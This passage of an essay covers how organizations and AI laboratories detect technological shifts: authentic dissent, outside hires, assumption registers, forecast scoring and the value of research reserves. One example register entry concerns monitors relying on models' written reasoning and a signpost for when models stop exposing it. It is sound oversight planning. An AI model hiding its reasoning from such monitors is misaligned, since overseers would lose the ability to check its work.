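Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report that in earlier research a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for their original view. They then compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to agree with the assigned position, one known to disagree with it, and one whose opinion was unknown. People exposed to the sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than people exposed to any of the devil's advocates, including the one who believed the assigned argument.

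These results are compatible with Schwenk's, because a devil's advocate can be better than no opposition and worse than a sincere opponent. The danger is that a company will appoint a devil's advocate, feel that it has heard the other side and become more confident.

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested real disagreement in groups of three choosing among four job candidates. The facts that all three members knew made the best candidate look worse than the others. Each member also had facts that the others lacked, and the group could identify the best candidate only by combining them. An AI laboratory may be in this position if one team knows that pre-training is slowing, another that automatic checkers have improved, and a third that longer answers are more accurate.

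| Before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Every member had all the facts | 19 | 100% |
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Members disagreed, and all were wrong | 46 | 26% |
| Members disagreed, and one was right | 42 | 62% |

Disagreement helped even when every opinion was wrong, because members who disagreed talked for longer and mentioned more of the facts. One group that agreed from the start exchanged no information. The benefit of disagreement when everyone was wrong is only just statistically significant, though, and an influential experiment by Stasser and Titus in 1985 had found no such benefit. Having a member who was right helped much more. The task also had a known correct answer, whereas dissenters at an AI laboratory may be wrong and the argument may continue for years.

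Disagreement also takes time. Groups with dissent talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for the others. The extra time is small for a decision about a large training run, but a company that reopened every decision would risk the failure trap.

Organizations can also silence or lose their dissenters. Polaroid's digital group was right about the filmless camera, but senior managers overruled the group. LeCun left Meta after losing influence there. Curley removed executives who opposed his plan at USA Today, which probably helped him carry it out but left him less able to tell if it was wrong. A practical compromise is to ask people for their forecasts in private before a meeting, then invite some of those whose forecasts differ most. This finds real dissenters without asking anyone to pretend to disagree, though a manager can still ignore them.

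### Hiring an outsider

An outsider hasn't spent years learning the company's view of its business, which may be why Heineman was able to help the North Western railroad. But outsiders bring their own mental models. When Kodak hired Perez from Hewlett-Packard, he invested in printers and ink, a business much like the one he had left.

Companies usually hire an outside leader when they are already in trouble, so simple comparisons with insiders can make outsiders look worse than they are. These comparisons can also make outsiders look better, because a company that has had an unusually bad year will often improve under anyone. Outsiders can also be expensive, and few organizations could afford what Meta spent when it hired Alexandr Wang. But at Intel, Andy Grove got some of the benefit of an outsider without hiring one, by asking what a new chief executive would do.

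### Someone responsible for the connections

The natural remedy for lost architectural knowledge is to make somebody responsible for how the parts work together, because a dissenter or a new chief executive may not notice that two teams should have started talking to each other. This person needs to know enough about each part to ask how a change in one will affect the others, and needs enough authority to make two teams change their plans.

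The evidence is mainly company histories, such as the contrast between ASML and GCA. Another example is USA Today, which created a "network editor" to help print reporters shape their stories for broadcast. ASML and USA Today both did well for a time, but they differed from their rivals in many other ways.

The work of coordinating teams rises quickly with their number. Six teams have 15 possible pairs and twelve have 66, so nobody can attend to every connection. The person in charge has to guess which ones matter, and an expert on the old design may choose those that mattered in it. Kasper's engineers did this when they judged Canon's machine by what had mattered in their own. A partial safeguard is to build a small version of the whole system early and see what goes wrong. For a laboratory, this could mean taking a small model through every stage of training, connecting it to its tools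 and running the safety tests before building the expensive version.

Google created a job of this kind in June 2025, when it made Koray Kavukcuoglu its chief AI architect to get the laboratory's models into Google's products faster. Gemini 3 followed in November and took the lead. But engineers date Google's neglect of coding to the same summer, so the new job did not prevent that mistake. The job was to connect models to existing products, while coding agents were becoming a new product.

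### Writing down assumptions

RAND, an American research institute, developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when many of the army's assumptions about its main opponent were about to fail. Planners take an existing plan and go through these steps:

1. List what has to be true for the plan to work.
2. Pick out the assumptions that events could plausibly overturn while the plan is in force.
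3. For each of these, choose a "signpost", an observable event that would show the assumption is failing.
4. Decide what could be done now to keep the assumption true.
5. Decide what to prepare in case it fails anyway.

The method requires people to agree beforehand on what failure would look like, which makes a bad result harder to explain away later. They don't have to predict which assumption will fail. If Polaroid had written down in 1991 what share of digital images it expected people to print by 1996, its managers would have found it harder to interpret a low figure as a sign that the market was undeveloped.

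A safety organization that tests new models for dangerous abilities could keep a register like this one:

| Assumption | Owner | Sign that it has failed | Review date | Prepared response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models write down the reasoning that our monitors need to see | Head of monitoring | A new model solves half of our hardest test problems without written reasoning | March 1, 2027 | Stop relying on written reasoning alone for that model |
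| Training computation tells us which models to test first | Head of policy | A model trained with under 10²⁵ operations matches one above that level on a dangerous-ability test | June 1, 2027 | Choose models by short ability tests instead |
| The most capable systems will be language models | A researcher who doubts it | Another kind of system beats the best language model on two of five tests chosen in advance | September 1, 2027 | Move two researchers to the new method for six months |

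The first assumption is reviewed first because it was already weakening in 2026. The third has a skeptical owner because someone whose career depends on language models might not look very hard for the sign. The thresholds are judgments, and another organization could reasonably choose different ones.

There seems to be no controlled test of whether organizations that plan this way miss fewer changes. A register of three assumptions might take only a few days to write and a few hours to review. The method's main weakness is that people rarely list what they consider obvious. Polaroid's managers might have written down assumptions about the price of image sensors and left out the assumption that customers wanted prints. Someone could also set a sign so extreme that it would appear only after the damage was done, or quietly move the review date. An outsider or a sincere dissenter can help with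 the list, and publishing the signs makes it harder to change them.

### Scoring forecasts, including false alarms

An organization that wants to know whose predictions to trust has to record all of them. A common way to score them is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

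| Forecaster | Stated chance | Score in the transition year | Average score over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmist | 80% every year | 0.04 | 0.58 |
| Steady | 10% every year | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Discerning | 40% in the transition year and two others, 5% in the rest | 0.36 | 0.07 |

The alarmist has by far the worst record, despite looking brilliant in the year everyone remembers. The discerning forecaster comes first despite two false alarms, but the lead over the steady forecaster is so small that ten answers could not show whether it came from skill. An organization would do better to score many smaller questions that can be answered within months, such as whether a certain kind of training will account for more than half of a laboratory's computing power.

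The best evidence that people can improve at forecasting comes from tournaments on world politics that American intelligence agencies funded from 2011 to 2015. Philip Tetlock, who helped lead the winning team, reported that about an hour of training improved accuracy by roughly 10 percent. Most questions were resolved within about a year, and it is uncertain how far the skill extends to rarer and larger changes. Scoring also gives people a reason to prefer questions they can answer, which may not be the important ones.

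Kokotajlo's group used a version of this remedy when it checked AI 2027 against measured progress. The check was useful whether or not the group's revised dates turn out to be more accurate. Most laboratories keep their internal forecasts private, so outsiders can't tell which ones score them.

### What a reserve is worth

All of these methods help an organization notice or understand a change, but it may also need people who already know how to use the new technique. It can keep a reserve, a fixed share of staff and computing power for alternatives to its main approach. Suppose the reserve reduces progress by 4 units a year but prevents a loss of 30 units when a transition comes. The reserve is then worth keeping if the yearly chance of a transition is above about 13 percent, or one transition every seven and a half years. At 20 percent, it prevents an average loss of 6 units a year, but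 at 10 percent it prevents only 3.

How often transitions come depends on what counts as one. The 14 years from 2013 to 2026 give these figures:

| Transitions counted | Yearly chance | Average saving a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language training, reasoning and coding agents | 21% | 6.4 | 4 |
| Language training and reasoning | 14% | 4.3 | 4 |
| Only changes as large as deep learning | 0% | 0 | 4 |

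The calculation also assumes that the reserve includes the right alternative. If it includes it only half the time, the average savings fall to 3.2 and 2.1, and the reserve loses money in every row. A laboratory can improve its chances by choosing alternatives that differ from one another. In May 2025 Google announced Gemini Diffusion, an experimental model that refines a whole passage of text at once instead of adding one token at a time. It hedges against a change in how language models generate text, but not against language models being the wrong approach.

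Even a worthwhile reserve will look like waste most of the time. If the chance of a transition is 20 percent a year, there is a 33 percent chance that none comes for five years. A manager who has to justify the reserve every year will probably cut it, so it needs a multi-year budget and an agreed date for deciding its future. The opposite failure is a reserve that nobody closes, where people work on unpromising ideas because the money is there.

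### Large runs and fast copying

The value of a reserve is different in AI than in most of the industries in these studies, partly because the main training runs are so large. A full run uses a large part of a laboratory's computing power, so the laboratory can't give its second-best idea an equal trial. It instead tests new methods on a small scale, where they may look worse than they are.

Suppose the current method scores 50 on some test with 1 unit of computing power and gains 5 points with every tenfold increase. A new method scores 42 but gains 9. With 10 units the current method leads by 55 to 51. The two tie at 60 with 100 units, and with 1,000 the new method leads by 69 to 65. A laboratory that ran one small trial would reject the better method. Two trials of different sizes would show the gap narrowing from 8 points to 4, using a small fraction of the computing power of a full run.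 Trends like this can level off, so the result would justify a larger trial but not an immediate switch.

Transitions in AI also come within a few years of each other, which makes a reserve more valuable, but its value falls when laboratories can copy one another quickly. If a laboratory that missed a transition could limit its loss to 10 units by copying a rival, the reserve would save 10 units instead of 30. With a 20 percent yearly chance of a transition, the expected saving would be 2 units a year against a cost of 4, and the chance would have to reach 40 percent for the reserve to break even. Google followed OpenAI into reasoning models within months, so waiting for somebody else to explore can be a sensible strategy, but only while somebody does explore and the knowledge keeps spreading.

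When one safety organization publishes a better way to test reasoning models, others can copy it within weeks. But a safety organization tries to have its tests and safeguards ready before a new kind of system causes harm, and a 15-month delay that loses a laboratory some customers could leave dangerous systems untested for that long. There may also be nobody to copy, because rival laboratories explore in the hope of profit, and a safety method for a system that doesn't exist yet has few buyers. In the calculation, a safety organization therefore often can't reduce its loss to 10 by copying, so a reserve may be worth keeping even when a laboratory would be right to do without one.

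A small safety organization may not be able to afford a reserve, but a funder can keep one across many groups by supporting a few whose methods would still be useful if something else replaced language models. The funder would have to accept that most of these groups will seem irrelevant for years, as MIRI's early theory does to many researchers now. Anthropic's interpretability team has kept doing some basic research alongside its practical work, which gives a single organization a smaller reserve.

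Copying can also spread an outdated assumption, as it did when California and New York reused the computation threshold from Biden's executive order.
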